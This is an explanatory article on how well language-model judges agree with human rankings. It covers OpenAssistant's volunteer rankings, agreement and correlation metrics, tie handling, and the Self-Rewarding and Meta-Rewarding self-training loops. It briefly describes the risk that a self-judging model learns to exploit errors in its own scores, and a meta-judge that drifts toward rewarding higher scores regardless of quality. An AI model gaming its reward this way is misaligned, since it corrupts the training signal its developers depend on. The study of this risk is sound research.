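# Do language-model judges keep agreeing with human rankings when models write the responses?

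## What does it mean for a judge to agree with human rankings?

A language-model judge is a large language model that developers prompt or train to grade responses. Given a question and one or more answers, it outputs a score, a choice or a ranking. Developers use judges to compare models, to filter training data, and to provide a training signal for another model. Because the judge replaces human graders in these jobs, developers test it on responses that humans have already ranked and count how often the two rankings match. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), a study of bias in judges, describes correlation with human preference as a common measure of judge quality.

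However, the responses that people ranked can come from different sources than the responses a judge later grades. OpenAssistant Conversations, a dataset widely used in research on training chat models, consists largely of replies written by volunteers, while in practice a judge mostly grades text written by models. A judge that closely matches human rankings of the volunteers' replies may not do so on model-written text, and testing this first requires defining what counts as a match.

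Cost is the main reason to use a language-model judge. *Expanding Relevance Judgments for Medical Case-based Retrieval Task with Multimodal LLMs* (2025) describes human evaluation as laborious, slow and hard to scale, even for a search task of ordinary size. Training needs far more judgments. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used a form of self-training in which a model judged its own answers and trained on them. Two rounds yielded 10,906 training pairs. Each pair came from four candidate answers, and the model scored every candidate three times, so the run needed at least 130,000 scores, more than most teams could pay people to produce.

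Judges come in several formats. A pointwise judge sees one response and assigns it a score. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) prints a typical prompt for this, which asks for some written reasoning and then a whole number from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. Yuan and colleagues used a five-point prompt that adds a point for each criterion the response meets. A pairwise judge sees two responses and picks the better one, and a listwise judge sees all the candidates at once and puts them in order. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), which concerns the grading of students' mathematics, links the pairwise format with collecting preferences and the pointwise format with rubric-based grading and reward modelling. (A reward model is a model that developers train on preference data to give each response a numerical score, for use as a training signal.)

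The formats also differ in cost. Ranking *n* responses by comparing every pair takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons. In *Solver-Independent Automated Problem Formulation via LLMs for High-Cost Simulation-Driven Design* (2025), ranking 15 items this way took 105 calls and cost $0.47, while a listwise judge took one call and cost $0.02. Their rank correlations were almost the same (0.85 and 0.86). A pointwise judge needs one call per response, and sorting its scores gives an order without further calls, but responses with the same score are tied.

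### How volunteers built OpenAssistant

OpenAssistant was an open-source effort to build a chat assistant. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues, 2023) describes how more than 13,500 volunteers produced its data through a website that gave them one small task at a time. A volunteer might write an opening prompt, reply as the assistant, write the user's next message, label someone else's message for spam and quality, or rank the replies to a message. The conversations therefore branch, because one prompt can have several replies and each reply can have its own continuations.

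Volunteers ranked two or more replies to the same message by dragging them into order. Under the guidelines, they were to put factual accuracy and helpfulness first, mark replies down for missing warnings and poor formatting, and disregard length. They were also to rank a reply that admitted ignorance below a correct reply and above a false one.

By 12 April 2023 the project had 161,443 messages in 35 languages, 69,614 of them in the assistant's role, along with 461,292 quality ratings. Of its 66,497 conversation trees, 52,159 were single prompts with no reply yet. The part fit for training and testing is smaller, with 10,364 finished trees and 88,838 messages, according to OpenAssistant's dataset card.

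Several volunteers independently ranked each set of replies, and the project merged their rankings with a variant of ranked pairs, Tideman's voting method. Under the settings Köpf and colleagues report, there were three volunteers per set. The method counts how many volunteers preferred each reply in every pair. It then locks in the results from strongest to weakest, skipping any that would create a cycle. If two volunteers rank A over B over C and one ranks B over A over C, then A and B each beat C three to zero, A beats B two to one, and the merged order is A, B, C.

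Merging the rankings hides how much the volunteers disagreed. Suppose three of them had ranked A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two of the three would then prefer A to B, two would prefer B to C, and two would prefer C to A. No ranking can match all three majorities, so the method drops one and still outputs a first, a second and a third. The released data include only the merged ranking, so readers can't tell this case from a unanimous vote.

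Köpf and colleagues cite the "high variance in human preferences" as their reason for merging several rankings, but they don't report how often the volunteers agreed with one another. The original plan included measuring agreement, according to the copy of the project's README file at Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. Without that figure, we can't tell whether a judge that matches the merged ranking on 75% of pairs is mediocre or about as good as another volunteer. The closest substitute comes from *OASST-ETC Dataset* (Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025), an eye-tracking study in which 24 people compared replies to 360 English prompts from Köpf and colleagues' dataset, choosing between the two most contrasting replies to each prompt. It reports that 107 of 326 pairs were unanimous, but participants could skip a third of their prompts, so many pairs had fewer than three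 raters and the count can't be converted into an agreement rate.

It is also uncertain who wrote some of the replies, because ChatGPT was already in wide use and some volunteers pasted its answers. The project's guidelines forbade this. The project banned the people it caught, deleted their contributions, and used automatic searches to remove messages with phrases such as "as a large language model". Köpf and colleagues accept that these measures cannot remove every pasted answer. A phrase search catches only careless copying, and the points system may have encouraged more careful copying, because a reply earned more points when other users ranked it highly.

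The copy of the data at Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets, shows the sort of thing that got through. One user asks what regulators can do about employers with too much power over wages, and one of the three replies explains where to keep the registration code of a computer program. The same contributor answers a question about economic history with a remark on the descendants of the painter Bouguereau. Both look like text from some other conversation. (Volunteers did rank the programming reply last.)

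The OpenAssistant project marks 8,576 messages in the full dataset as synthetic. No rows in the Hugging Face copy carry that mark, but a message is marked only if someone declared it synthetic. *A Survey of LLM Prompt Datasets* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) classifies the dataset as human-generated based on dataset cards, documentation and sampled prompts, none of which tests whether people wrote the replies. The dataset is therefore best described as human-written with an unknown share of model-written text. If that share matters, it probably makes OpenAssistant more like model-written text, which would shrink any difference between a judge's agreement with human rankings on OpenAssistant and on model-written text.

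The human rankings also reflect a particular group of people. The contributors who answered a survey were 89.1% male with a median age of 26, and a small number of heavy users did a large share of the work.

### Agreement, exact match and correlation

In one example from the Hugging Face copy, a volunteer asked for a short introduction to monopsony (a market with only one buyer) with examples from the labour market. The merged ranking puts three of the replies in the order A, B, C, best first. A hypothetical pointwise judge gives 4 points to A, 5 to B and 3 to C, so its order is B, A, C.

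Agreement is the share of response pairs that the judge and the human ranking put in the same order. Three responses, A, B and C, make three pairs. If the judge matches the human ranking on A–C and B–C but not on A–B, agreement is 2/3, or 67%. Yuan and colleagues call this measure pairwise accuracy. They also report exact match, which requires the whole order to be the same, so the judge scores zero on that measure here.

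Kendall's correlation, written τ, is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. In the example τ = (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33. Spearman's correlation, ρ, works with positions instead of pairs. It takes the difference *d* between each reply's place in the two orders and squares it, and for *n* replies

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

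A and B are each one place off, so the squared rank differences sum to 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/24 = 0.5. Both correlations range from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for an identical order.

When there are no ties, Kendall's correlation (τ) can be calculated directly from agreement. If two rankings put a share *p* of pairs in the same order, they put 1 − *p* in the opposite order, so τ = *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1. This formula lets us compare studies that report τ with studies that report agreement. In *Is ChatGPT a Better Explainer than My Professor?* (2024), three paid annotators each ranked three explanations on 104 tasks. Two of them reached a Kendall correlation of 0.42, which means they ordered about 71% of pairs the same way and disagreed on the other 29%.

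Converting between pairwise agreement and rank correlation needs some care when prompts have different numbers of replies. A prompt with two replies contributes one pair and a prompt with four contributes six, so agreement pooled over all pairs gives more weight to prompts with more replies, while averaging the correlations from each prompt does not.

Three replies allow only six orders, which makes it easy to see what guessing would achieve.

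| Judge's order, when people rank A, B, C | Agreement | Exact match | Kendall's τ | Spearman's ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 100% | yes | 1 | 1 |
| B, A, C or A, C, B | 67% | no | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| B, C, A or C, A, B | 33% | no | −0.33 | −0.5 |
| C, B, A | 0% | no | −1 | −1 |

A judge that guesses at random picks each of the six possible orders of three replies equally often. Its agreement averages 50%, both correlations average zero, and it gets the exact order right one time in six (17%). The chance of an exact match is one in two with two replies and one in 24 with four. An exact-match rate is therefore hard to interpret without the number of replies per prompt. That number averages 2.85 in the test set that Yuan and colleagues drew from OpenAssistant.

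Cohen's kappa measures how often two raters' labels match, corrected for chance. It equals (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is the share of items on which their labels match and *p*ₑ is the share that would match if each rater assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. For a pairwise judge, the labels are "first is better" and "second is better". If judge and human both use each label half the time, *p*ₑ is one half and kappa is again 2*p* − 1.

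When nearly all the labels are the same, raw agreement can be high even though kappa is zero. In *ragR* (2026), which presents software for assessing answers that models base on retrieved documents, one annotator marked all 30 statements in a test as supported and the other marked 29. They agreed on 97% of the statements, but chance alone would produce the same rate, so kappa is zero. *RideWay* (2026), a benchmark for models that use software tools, has a less extreme case. Two annotators gave the same label to 78.3% of 23 pairs, with a kappa of 0.658. An automatic measure of efficiency matched one of the annotators on 52.2% of the pairs, but its kappa was only 0.179.

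Some studies measure agreement on grades rather than rankings, and the result depends on how close two grades must be to count as agreement. In *ProactBench* (2026), a GPT-5.4 judge graded model-written responses as fail, partial or pass. It gave the same grade as the human consensus on 64.4% of 45 items and came within one step on 93.3%. Under the looser rule, the judge and the humans disagree only when one gives a fail and the other a pass.

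### What ties do to the number

The merged human ranking in OpenAssistant has no ties, but a judge often gives several replies the same score. Yuan and colleagues noticed that many replies received a 4 out of 5. In the monopsony example, suppose the judge had given A and B 4 points each and C 3. It would have ordered two pairs correctly and left A and B tied. Its agreement with the human ranking would be 83% (2.5/3) if the tie counts as half right, 67% if it counts as wrong, and 100% if it is left out.

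The effect does not wash out in larger samples. Take a judge that orders 50 pairs in 100 correctly and 20 incorrectly, and ties on 30:

| Treatment of ties | Calculation | Agreement | A guessing judge with the same ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half right | (50 + 15)/100 | 65% | 50% |
| Wrong | 50/100 | 50% | 35% |
| Left out | 50/70 | 71% | 50% |

Counting ties as wrong lowers the score expected from guessing, so a score below 50% need not mean that the judge does worse than chance. Leaving ties out overstates the agreement of a judge that ties on the hard pairs and separates only the easy ones. Counting ties as half keeps the expected score from guessing at 50%. It also keeps agreement directly convertible to the simplest form of Kendall's correlation, in which a tied pair adds nothing to the numerator. With 50 agreements, 20 disagreements and 30 ties, agreement is 65% and the correlation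 is (50 − 20)/100 = 0.30, which equals 2 × 0.65 − 1. Statistical software often computes a variant, τ-b, which shrinks the denominator when there are ties and gives 0.36 for these 100 pairs.

Ties lower the exact-match rate more than the other measures, because a single tie prevents a match. A judge that assigned whole-number scores from 0 to 5 at random would give three replies three different scores only 56% of the time. Its exact-match rate would be 9%, compared with 17% if it ranked the replies at random without ties.

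Yuan and colleagues do not state which rule for ties they used to calculate pairwise accuracy. In training, they average three scores for each answer, which breaks some ties, and discard any pair whose scores are still equal. Agreement with ties left out, together with the number of pairs that remain, is therefore more relevant to the effect on training.

### Which pairs the judge is comparing

An agreement figure is also specific to the kind of pair the judge compares, which may be two human-written answers, two model-written answers, or one of each.

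OpenAssistant tests judges on pairs of human-written answers, apart from any text the volunteers pasted in. Self-training depends on comparisons between two model-written answers, usually from the same model. Yuan and colleagues sampled four answers to each prompt from the model in training, scored them, and trained the model to favour the highest-scoring answer over the lowest-scoring one. Mixed pairs, with one human-written answer and one model-written answer, arise when somebody measures a model against a human reference answer. They also occur in SPIN, a training method that Zixiang Chen and colleagues proposed in 2024, which uses no judge and takes the human-written answer as the winner and the model's own answer as the loser.

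A distribution shift occurs when developers use a judge on responses that differ from those on which they trained or validated it. Going from OpenAssistant to self-training is one example, and good agreement before the shift does not guarantee good agreement after it. Consider an extreme case of source preference, in which a judge measures quality perfectly but then adds a point to anything a model wrote. It would agree perfectly with human rankings when both answers came from humans or both came from models, because the extra point would go to neither or to both. It would make mistakes only on mixed pairs. A judge that responded only to spelling and layout might do quite well on volunteers' replies, some of which are careful and some sloppy, but do no better than guessing on four tidy answers from one model.

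Real scoring prompts can partly resemble the first judge. Yuan and colleagues used one that awards the fourth point only if the response is "clearly written from an AI Assistant's perspective". OpenAssistant's volunteers also wrote in that role, but a model can presumably maintain it more easily.

The OpenAssistant team first planned to sample several completions for each prompt and have users rank them, much as OpenAI had done for InstructGPT, according to the README copy at Ecosyste.ms. They instead trained their reward models on rankings of human-written messages, which they were already collecting for quality control. The models they trained against these reward models did not improve as uniformly as OpenAI's had. Köpf and colleagues suggested that ranking human-written messages instead of model outputs might explain part of the gap, but they had not yet collected the rankings of their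 own models' answers needed to test this.

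## What happened to agreement on OpenAssistant when judges trained on their own answers?

Two later projects offer evidence about Köpf and colleagues' suspicion. Each put a judge through several rounds of self-training and measured its agreement with OpenAssistant's human rankings after every round. Agreement rose throughout the first project. In the second, it rose and then fell back to where it had started. The researchers attributed the drop to a distribution shift between human-written and model-written responses.

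### The Self-Rewarding loop

Yuan and colleagues began with Llama 2 70B, a language model from Meta that had not yet learned to follow instructions. They trained it on 3,200 English OpenAssistant replies, each from the first turn of a conversation and ranked best by the volunteers. The resulting model could answer questions and, when prompted, score answers, although it had seen no examples of scoring.

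The next step was to train the judge, using only replies written by volunteers. OpenAssistant supplies rankings but no scores or reasons, so Yuan and colleagues had their model write a short justification and a score out of five for each reply. They kept these evaluations only where the scores put the replies in the same order as the human ranking. They also discarded some of the 4s because so many replies got that score. This left 1,630 examples for training and 541 for testing.

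The self-training loop then used new prompts that a separate model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, wrote in the style of OpenAssistant's. The model in training answered each prompt, scored its own answers, and trained on the best and worst with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the higher-scoring answer in each pair more likely relative to the other.

Throughout the loop, the judge scored only model-written answers, and nobody checked its scores against human opinion. The loop also produced no new examples of judging, so any change in the judge was a side effect of training the same model to answer.

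After each round Yuan and colleagues tested the judge on the held-out volunteers' replies:

| Judge | Agreement | Kendall's τ | Spearman's ρ | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before judge training | 65.1% | 0.233 | 0.253 | 10.1% |
| After judge training on human-ranked replies | 78.7% | 0.253 | 0.279 | 13.1% |
| After one round on its own answers | 80.4% | 0.315 | 0.331 | 14.3% |
| After two rounds on its own answers | 81.7% | 0.324 | 0.349 | 14.3% |

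They suggest that the model became a better judge because it became better at following instructions in general, and judging is one more instruction to follow. (They call the last three rows iterations 1 to 3, so their three iterations contain only two rounds of self-training.)

### Ties behind the 81.7% figure

The agreement figures don't fit the correlations if the judge gives every reply a different score. Without ties, τ = 2*p* − 1, so 81.7% agreement would imply a correlation of 0.63, about twice the reported 0.324. The reported exact-match rate of 14.3% is also too low. On prompts with three replies, guessing would get the whole order right one time in six. A judge that gets the order wrong can have at most two of the three pairs right, so to average 81.7% on these prompts without ties, it would need the whole order right at least 45% of the time.

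Ties probably explain the mismatch. Yuan and colleagues may have left tied pairs out of the agreement figure but kept them in the correlation, where they add nothing to the numerator. The correlation would then equal 2*p* − 1 multiplied by the share of pairs without a tie. For the final judge, that share would be 0.324/0.634, or 51%, which means the judge tied on about half of all pairs. Frequent ties would also lower the exact-match rate.

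The other simple rules for counting ties don't fit the reported figures. If ties counted as half right, the correlation would again be 0.63. If they counted as wrong, at most 18.3% of pairs could be in the opposite order, and the correlation would be at least 0.63. Counting ties as right could produce both 81.7% agreement and a correlation of 0.324, but it doesn't fit another result from the same work. With a scoring prompt that described five quality levels instead of adding up points, Yuan and colleagues got 26.6% agreement and a correlation of −0.16. If ties had counted as right, 73.4% of pairs would have been in the opposite order, and the correlation would have been at most −0.47.

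This is an inference from the published numbers. Yuan and colleagues may also have averaged their measures across prompts in some way that widens the gap. If the inference holds, though, judge training on human rankings achieved less than it seems. It raised agreement by 13.6 points and the correlation by only 0.02, because the share of tied pairs would have gone from 23% to 56%. Most of the gain would come from leaving more pairs out of the count. With ties as half right, the four judges score about 62%, 63%, 66% and 66%, and the first round of self-training accounts for most of the improvement. (These tie shares assume the simplest form of Kendall's correlation. Under τ-b, the final judge would have tied on about three pairs in four.)

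Yuan and colleagues also checked how often a reply with a perfect score was the one people ranked first. For the final judge, this was 43.2%. Prompts have 2.85 replies on average, so a reply picked at random would be ranked first about 35% of the time. The judge's perfect scores reflect something people value, but they are a weak guide to which reply people liked best.

### The Meta-Rewarding loop

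The 2024 preprint *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* proposed adding judge training to the loop. Wu, Yuan and colleagues, who published the peer-reviewed version at a language-processing conference in 2025, argued that a model whose judging doesn't improve will soon stop learning from its own scores, or will learn to exploit errors in them.

Their seed model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a much smaller model that Meta had already trained to follow instructions. They first trained it as a judge on the evaluation data that Yuan and colleagues had built from OpenAssistant, so volunteers had again written the responses. Agreement barely changed, rising from 62.81% to 63.20%. One possible reason is that their learning rate (the setting that controls the size of each update) was about a hundredth of the one in the earlier project.

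In each round the model then wrote seven answers to each of 5,000 prompts and judged every answer eleven times, for up to 385,000 judgments per round. Wu and colleagues averaged the eleven scores and built training pairs much as before, but added a rule that favoured shorter answers when scores were close.

To train the judge, they took the answer to each prompt whose eleven scores varied most. A *meta-judge*, which is the same model with a third prompt, compared the judgments of that answer two at a time and chose the more accurate one. Eleven judgments make 55 pairs, and the meta-judge saw each pair in both orders, because models often favour whichever text comes first. Wu and colleagues also gave less weight to wins from the favoured position:

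ω₁ = *wins in second place* / *all wins*, ω₂ = *wins in first place* / *all wins*.

If the meta-judge picks the first judgment 68% of the time, a win from first place counts 0.32 and a win from second place counts 0.68. They then fitted a rating ε to each judgment, much like a chess rating, under which judgment *m* beats judgment *n* with probability

e^(ε*ₘ* − ε*ₙ*) / (1 + e^(ε*ₘ* − ε*ₙ*)).

The highest-rated and lowest-rated judgments of the answer formed a DPO pair, after a filter removed very long judgments. This process used no human rankings. The model learned to write judgments that the same model, in a different role, rated as accurate.

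Wu and colleagues trained the model to both answer and judge in rounds 1 and 2, and only to answer in rounds 3 and 4. They note that the meta-judge's position bias hindered further improvement in round 3. For comparison, they ran a Self-Rewarding baseline from the same starting point, with the same length rule but no judge training during the loop.

The authorship of the responses differs between stages, which matters for interpreting the results:

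| Stage | Who wrote the responses | What trained the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Initial judge training, both projects | Volunteers | Evaluations that matched the human rankings |
| Self-Rewarding, every round | The model in training | Nothing directly |
| Meta-Rewarding, rounds 1 and 2 | The model in training | The meta-judge's choices |
| Meta-Rewarding, rounds 3 and 4 | The model in training | Nothing directly |
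| Test against human rankings, both projects | Volunteers | – |
| Test against GPT-4, Meta-Rewarding only | The seed model | – |

### Agreement with the volunteers' rankings

The human test in Meta-Rewarding has 190 prompts with 580 human-written replies. It is probably close to the earlier test, because 541 examples at 2.85 replies per prompt also make 190 prompts. Wu and colleagues report agreement with and without ties, and Spearman's correlation averaged over prompts:

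| Judge | Agreement | Ties left out | Spearman's ρ | Pairs right / wrong / tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed model | 62.81% | 64.18% | 0.315 | 371 / 207 / 62 |
| After initial judge training | 63.20% | 64.59% | 0.321 | 374 / 205 / 61 |
| Self-Rewarding, round 1 | 63.04% | 65.04% | 0.298 | 361 / 194 / 85 |
| Self-Rewarding, round 2 | 64.14% | 67.17% | 0.347 | 354 / 173 / 113 |
| Self-Rewarding, round 3 | 60.23% | 61.63% | 0.251 | 347 / 216 / 77 |
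| Self-Rewarding, round 4 | 61.48% | 62.22% | 0.283 | 374 / 227 / 39 |
| Meta-Rewarding, round 1 | 57.73% | 61.98% | 0.210 | 256 / 157 / 227 |
| Meta-Rewarding, round 2 | 66.64% | 68.33% | 0.382 | 397 / 184 / 59 |
| Meta-Rewarding, round 3 | 63.35% | 65.24% | 0.329 | 366 / 195 / 79 |
| Meta-Rewarding, round 4 | 62.96% | 64.82% | 0.326 | 363 / 197 / 80 |

The last column is a reconstruction. All twenty agreement figures fit a test of 640 pairs in which ties count as half right, if Wu and colleagues truncated the percentages instead of rounding them. For Meta-Rewarding's second round, 397 right answers and 59 ties give (397 + 29.5)/640, or 66.64%. Leaving out the ties gives 397/581, or 68.33%.

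Agreement with human rankings peaked at 66.64% in round 2 of Meta-Rewarding and ended round 4 at 62.96%, within a quarter of a point of its value before the first round. The baseline also peaked in round 2, at 64.14%, and ended lower than it started. Over the same four rounds, both models' answers won more and more often in GPT-4's comparisons, so the training was still changing how the models answered.

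Meta-Rewarding's low agreement in the first round is largely due to ties. The judge tied on 227 of the 640 pairs in that round and 59 in the next. Wu and colleagues noticed that judge training led the model to give scores such as 4.5, 4.75 and 4.9, although the prompt asks for whole numbers. Fractional scores separate replies that would otherwise tie, so they may account for much of the recovery in agreement.

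These results are consistent with the steady rise in the earlier project. Yuan and colleagues stopped after two rounds of self-training. Agreement for Wu and colleagues' baseline was also above its starting point after two rounds, then fell in the third.

The two projects' best judges are much closer in rank correlation than in agreement. Yuan and colleagues' judge has 81.7% agreement and a Spearman correlation of 0.349, while Meta-Rewarding's second-round judge has 66.64% agreement and a Spearman correlation of 0.382. The reconstructed counts give the Meta-Rewarding judge a Kendall correlation of (397 − 184)/640 = 0.33, close to the 0.324 that Yuan and colleagues reported for theirs. We would expect this similarity if the 81.7% leaves out about half the pairs.

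### GPT-4 in place of people

Wu and colleagues also tested the judge on model-written responses, which are closer to what it grades during training. The seed model wrote responses to a set of OpenAssistant prompts. They had no human rankings of such responses, so they used GPT-4 (gpt-4-1106-preview) as a stand-in.

Wu and colleagues ran the test in two ways. In the first, the seed model wrote two responses per prompt and GPT-4 compared them in both orders. They kept the 170 pairs on which GPT-4 made the same choice both times, and every judge then scored those pairs. In the second, the seed model wrote seven responses per prompt, each judge picked the responses it scored highest and lowest, and GPT-4 chose the better of the two.

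| Judge | Fixed pairs | Fixed pairs, ties left out | Judge's own pairs | Judge's own pairs, ties left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed model | 55.95% | 56.49% | 55.80% | 61.03% |
| After initial judge training | 51.48% | 51.79% | 61.66% | 73.51% |
| Self-Rewarding, round 1 | 56.54% | 57.97% | 55.17% | 59.59% |
| Self-Rewarding, round 2 | 52.67% | 53.43% | 54.89% | 60.00% |
| Self-Rewarding, round 3 | 55.65% | 55.90% | 61.13% | 72.68% |
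| Self-Rewarding, round 4 | 52.97% | 53.12% | 64.44% | 78.42% |
| Meta-Rewarding, round 1 | 56.54% | 57.23% | 60.06% | 68.75% |
| Meta-Rewarding, round 2 | 55.05% | 56.58% | 61.57% | 72.34% |
| Meta-Rewarding, round 3 | 58.63% | 61.24% | 63.43% | 76.80% |
| Meta-Rewarding, round 4 | 57.44% | 59.54% | 64.50% | 79.33% |

The fixed pairs only weakly support Wu and colleagues' conclusion that judge training brought the model's judgments substantially closer to GPT-4's. Agreement on these pairs ranges from 51% to 59%, not far above guessing, and with 170 pairs each figure has a standard error of almost 4 points. In round 4, Meta-Rewarding leads the baseline by 4.5 points, or about eight pairs.

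Agreement rises more clearly on the pairs each judge picks itself, but those pairs differ from judge to judge. A judge can score well if its top and bottom choices are far apart in quality, even if it orders the five responses in between badly. This matters for self-training, which uses only the top and bottom responses. However, the baseline had caught up on this measure by round 4 (64.44% against 64.50%) without any judge training in the loop.

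GPT-4's judgments of these responses may also be unreliable. The two columns for the judges' own pairs imply that about half of the pairs in every row count as ties. Each judge's pairs were made from the responses it scored highest and lowest, so most of these ties probably occurred because GPT-4 changed its choice when the order of the responses changed. If GPT-4 can't choose consistently in half of the pairs, its preferences on the rest may not closely match human preferences either.

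Agreement was 63% on human-written replies and 55% on the seed model's responses. This difference doesn't establish that judges are worse at grading model-written text, because the two figures differ in both who wrote the responses and who rated them, and two answers from one model may be closer in quality.

### Is the fall larger than chance?

Wu and colleagues give no error margins for the human test. If the 640 pairs were independent, a single agreement figure near 63% would have a standard error of √(0.63 × 0.37/640), or 1.9 points. They aren't independent, because pairs from the same prompt share replies and a merged ranking. If each prompt carried only as much information as a single pair, the standard error would be 3.5 points.

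Every judge was tested on the same pairs, so the difference between two judges is more precise than these figures suggest. How much more depends on how many pairs they ordered differently, which Wu and colleagues don't report. Meta-Rewarding's fall from round 2 to round 4 amounts to 23.5 pairs. If exactly one of the two judges was right on 150 pairs, chance would typically produce a gap of about 12, so the fall would be roughly two standard errors, without allowing for shared prompts. The fall is also measured from the best of four rounds, which exaggerates it. The baseline's fall of 25 pairs between rounds 2 and 3 is some confirmation, but both runs started from the same model and used the same test, so chance alone can't be ruled out.

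A much larger test makes a real decline more plausible. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small Google model, Gemma-4 4B, to argue moral dilemmas. The model wrote eight arguments for each prompt and compared them in pairs, and its verdicts were used as the reward. As in the Self-Rewarding baseline, the model was not trained to judge, but its judging changed because it used the same weights to write and judge. They then tested the judge on 15,000 pairs of human-written arguments that crowdworkers had rated for quality. They counted a pair as resolved only if the judge chose the same argument in both orders.

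After training, the judge failed to reach a verdict on 47.3% of pairs, up from 33.5%. On the 6,433 pairs that both versions resolved, accuracy barely changed (82.4% before and 82.2% after). If we count an unresolved pair as half right, agreement fell from about 69% to between 64% and 67%. This range assumes that the trained judge's accuracy on the other pairs it resolved was between 50%, the rate expected from guessing, and 82%. The drop of 2 to 5 points on human-written text is similar to the one in Meta-Rewarding and comes from a far larger sample, but it reflects a single training run on one subject.

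### Crowded scores and a biased meta-judge

As Meta-Rewarding's judge trained, its mean score for responses from the seed model rose from 4.1 to above 4.7 in two rounds. When most scores are just below 5, the gaps between them shrink, and random variation in scoring can more easily reverse the ranking of two replies.

The meta-judge probably caused much of this. When it compared two judgments of the same answer, it chose the one with the higher score 63% of the time at first and 98% of the time after one round of training. With a preference that strong, the training pairs mostly teach the judge to give higher scores, whatever the answer is like. The meta-judge also chose the first judgment more often after training, rising from 44% to 68% of the time overall and from 48% to 88% when the two scores were equal.

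Both problems are serious for the method, but they arose too early to explain the fall in agreement. The heavily biased meta-judge appears to have supplied the judge's training data for round 2, which produced the best agreement with people. Wu and colleagues stopped using that meta-judge afterwards. The scores had also crowded towards 5 by the end of round 2. Crowding could still have hurt the later judges if it got worse, but Wu and colleagues show the score distribution only up to round 2.

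The number of tied pairs is also evidence against crowding. Meta-Rewarding's ties rose only from 59 to 80 between rounds 2 and 4, and agreement fell by about 3.5 points even with ties excluded. In the baseline, ties fell from 113 to 39 over the same rounds, while wrongly ordered pairs rose from 173 to 227.

### The end of judge training

Meta-Rewarding's agreement began to fall in the first round without judge training, so stopping that training may have caused the decline. Two later projects kept training their judges and reported continued gains. In *J-Zero* (2026), which retrains the judge in every round, accuracy on RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, rose from 92.61% to 93.95%. Nearly all the gain came on hard pairs (85.08% to 89.85%), while accuracy on easy pairs fell slightly. *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025) trained a judge of images and text for four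 rounds, with an average gain of 10% in the first round and about 3% in each later one.

These results suggest that a judge can keep improving while its training continues. Neither project reports what happens when judge training stops partway, and neither tested its judge on OpenAssistant's human-written replies. Meta-Rewarding's baseline is a more direct check on whether stopping judge training lowers agreement. The baseline never had judge training, and its agreement still fell in round 3. Stopping judge training may have contributed to Meta-Rewarding's fall, but the baseline's fall must have had another cause, unless it was chance.

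### The distribution-shift explanation

The 2024 preprint of *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* calls the fall in agreement "likely due to a distribution shift" between the model's responses and those that people wrote. The human test used the same human-written replies in every round, so it did not measure whether the judge agreed with people about model-written answers. Only the training material changed, from volunteers' replies to the model's own answers. If the preprint's explanation is right, training on model-written text made the judge worse at grading human-written text.

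That would matter to somebody who wanted to use the judge on human-written text. It would not necessarily harm self-training, because the judge never grades volunteers' replies in the training loop. Over the same rounds, the judge could have become better or worse at ranking the model's own answers. Wu and colleagues never asked people to rank those answers, so we can't tell from their results.

Some of the evidence fits the explanation. Agreement with people fell in both runs after more rounds on model-written answers, while agreement with GPT-4 on the seed model's responses did not fall in the same way. For Meta-Rewarding, agreement with GPT-4 rose between rounds 2 and 4, from 55.05% to 57.44% on the fixed pairs and from 61.57% to 64.50% on the judge's own pairs. However, these changes are small compared with their likely error.

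The first two rounds are harder to reconcile with a distribution shift. The model trained on its own answers in those rounds too, yet by the end of round 2 agreement with the volunteers' rankings had risen in Meta-Rewarding, its baseline and the earlier project. A shift could still be responsible if each round's answers move further from human writing and the damage builds up. Wu and colleagues did not measure whether the answers move further away.

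General forgetting could also explain the fall in agreement. Repeated training to write answers might weaken the model's ability to judge any text, including its own. To distinguish this from a distribution shift, researchers could have people rank a few hundred of the model's own answers, then test the judges from rounds 2 and 4 on them. Agreement would fall on both the model's answers and the volunteers' replies if the cause were general forgetting, but only on the volunteers' replies if it were a distribution shift.

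The peer-reviewed version from Wu and colleagues keeps the human test results but omits the sentence about the distribution shift, in which they also acknowledged that the improvement did not last. It also omits a limitation stated in the preprint, that the judge had improved little on responses it had not generated itself. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, still repeats the distribution-shift explanation without testing it further. It describes the improvement as slowing in later rounds, but agreement with people fell in those rounds.

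There is some direct evidence that a judge can work differently on human-written and model-written text. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues had their judge give an overall verdict on each argument and separate verdicts on its logic, rhetoric and dialectic (roughly, how well it deals with opposing views). On human-written arguments, the overall verdict matched the verdict on rhetoric most often. On the model's own arguments, it followed dialectic most closely, with an average Spearman correlation of 0.94, and rhetoric least, at 0.53. They had no human ratings of the model's arguments, so they could not tell whether the judge's accuracy also differed.

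## Do judges match people less well on model-written text?

To tell whether judges match people less well on model-written text, researchers need human ratings of both model-written and human-written text. The Meta-Rewarding project had human ratings only for replies written by volunteers. A much broader 2024 study had ratings for both, and every judge in it matched people better on human-written text, but the two kinds of text came from different tasks, which probably explains much of the gap.

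### Twenty datasets and eleven judges

For *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) combined 20 existing datasets of human-rated text into JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of over 70,000 items. They then had 11 language models rate the same items, using the human raters' original instructions where available. The judges included GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1 70B, which were strong models in 2024 but are now several generations old.

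Bavaresco and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa (κ), which corrects for chance, on datasets where human raters had chosen between labels such as "safe" and "unsafe". They used Spearman's correlation (ρ) where raters had given grades on a scale. If a judge model refused to answer or wrote something other than a rating, they substituted a random rating.

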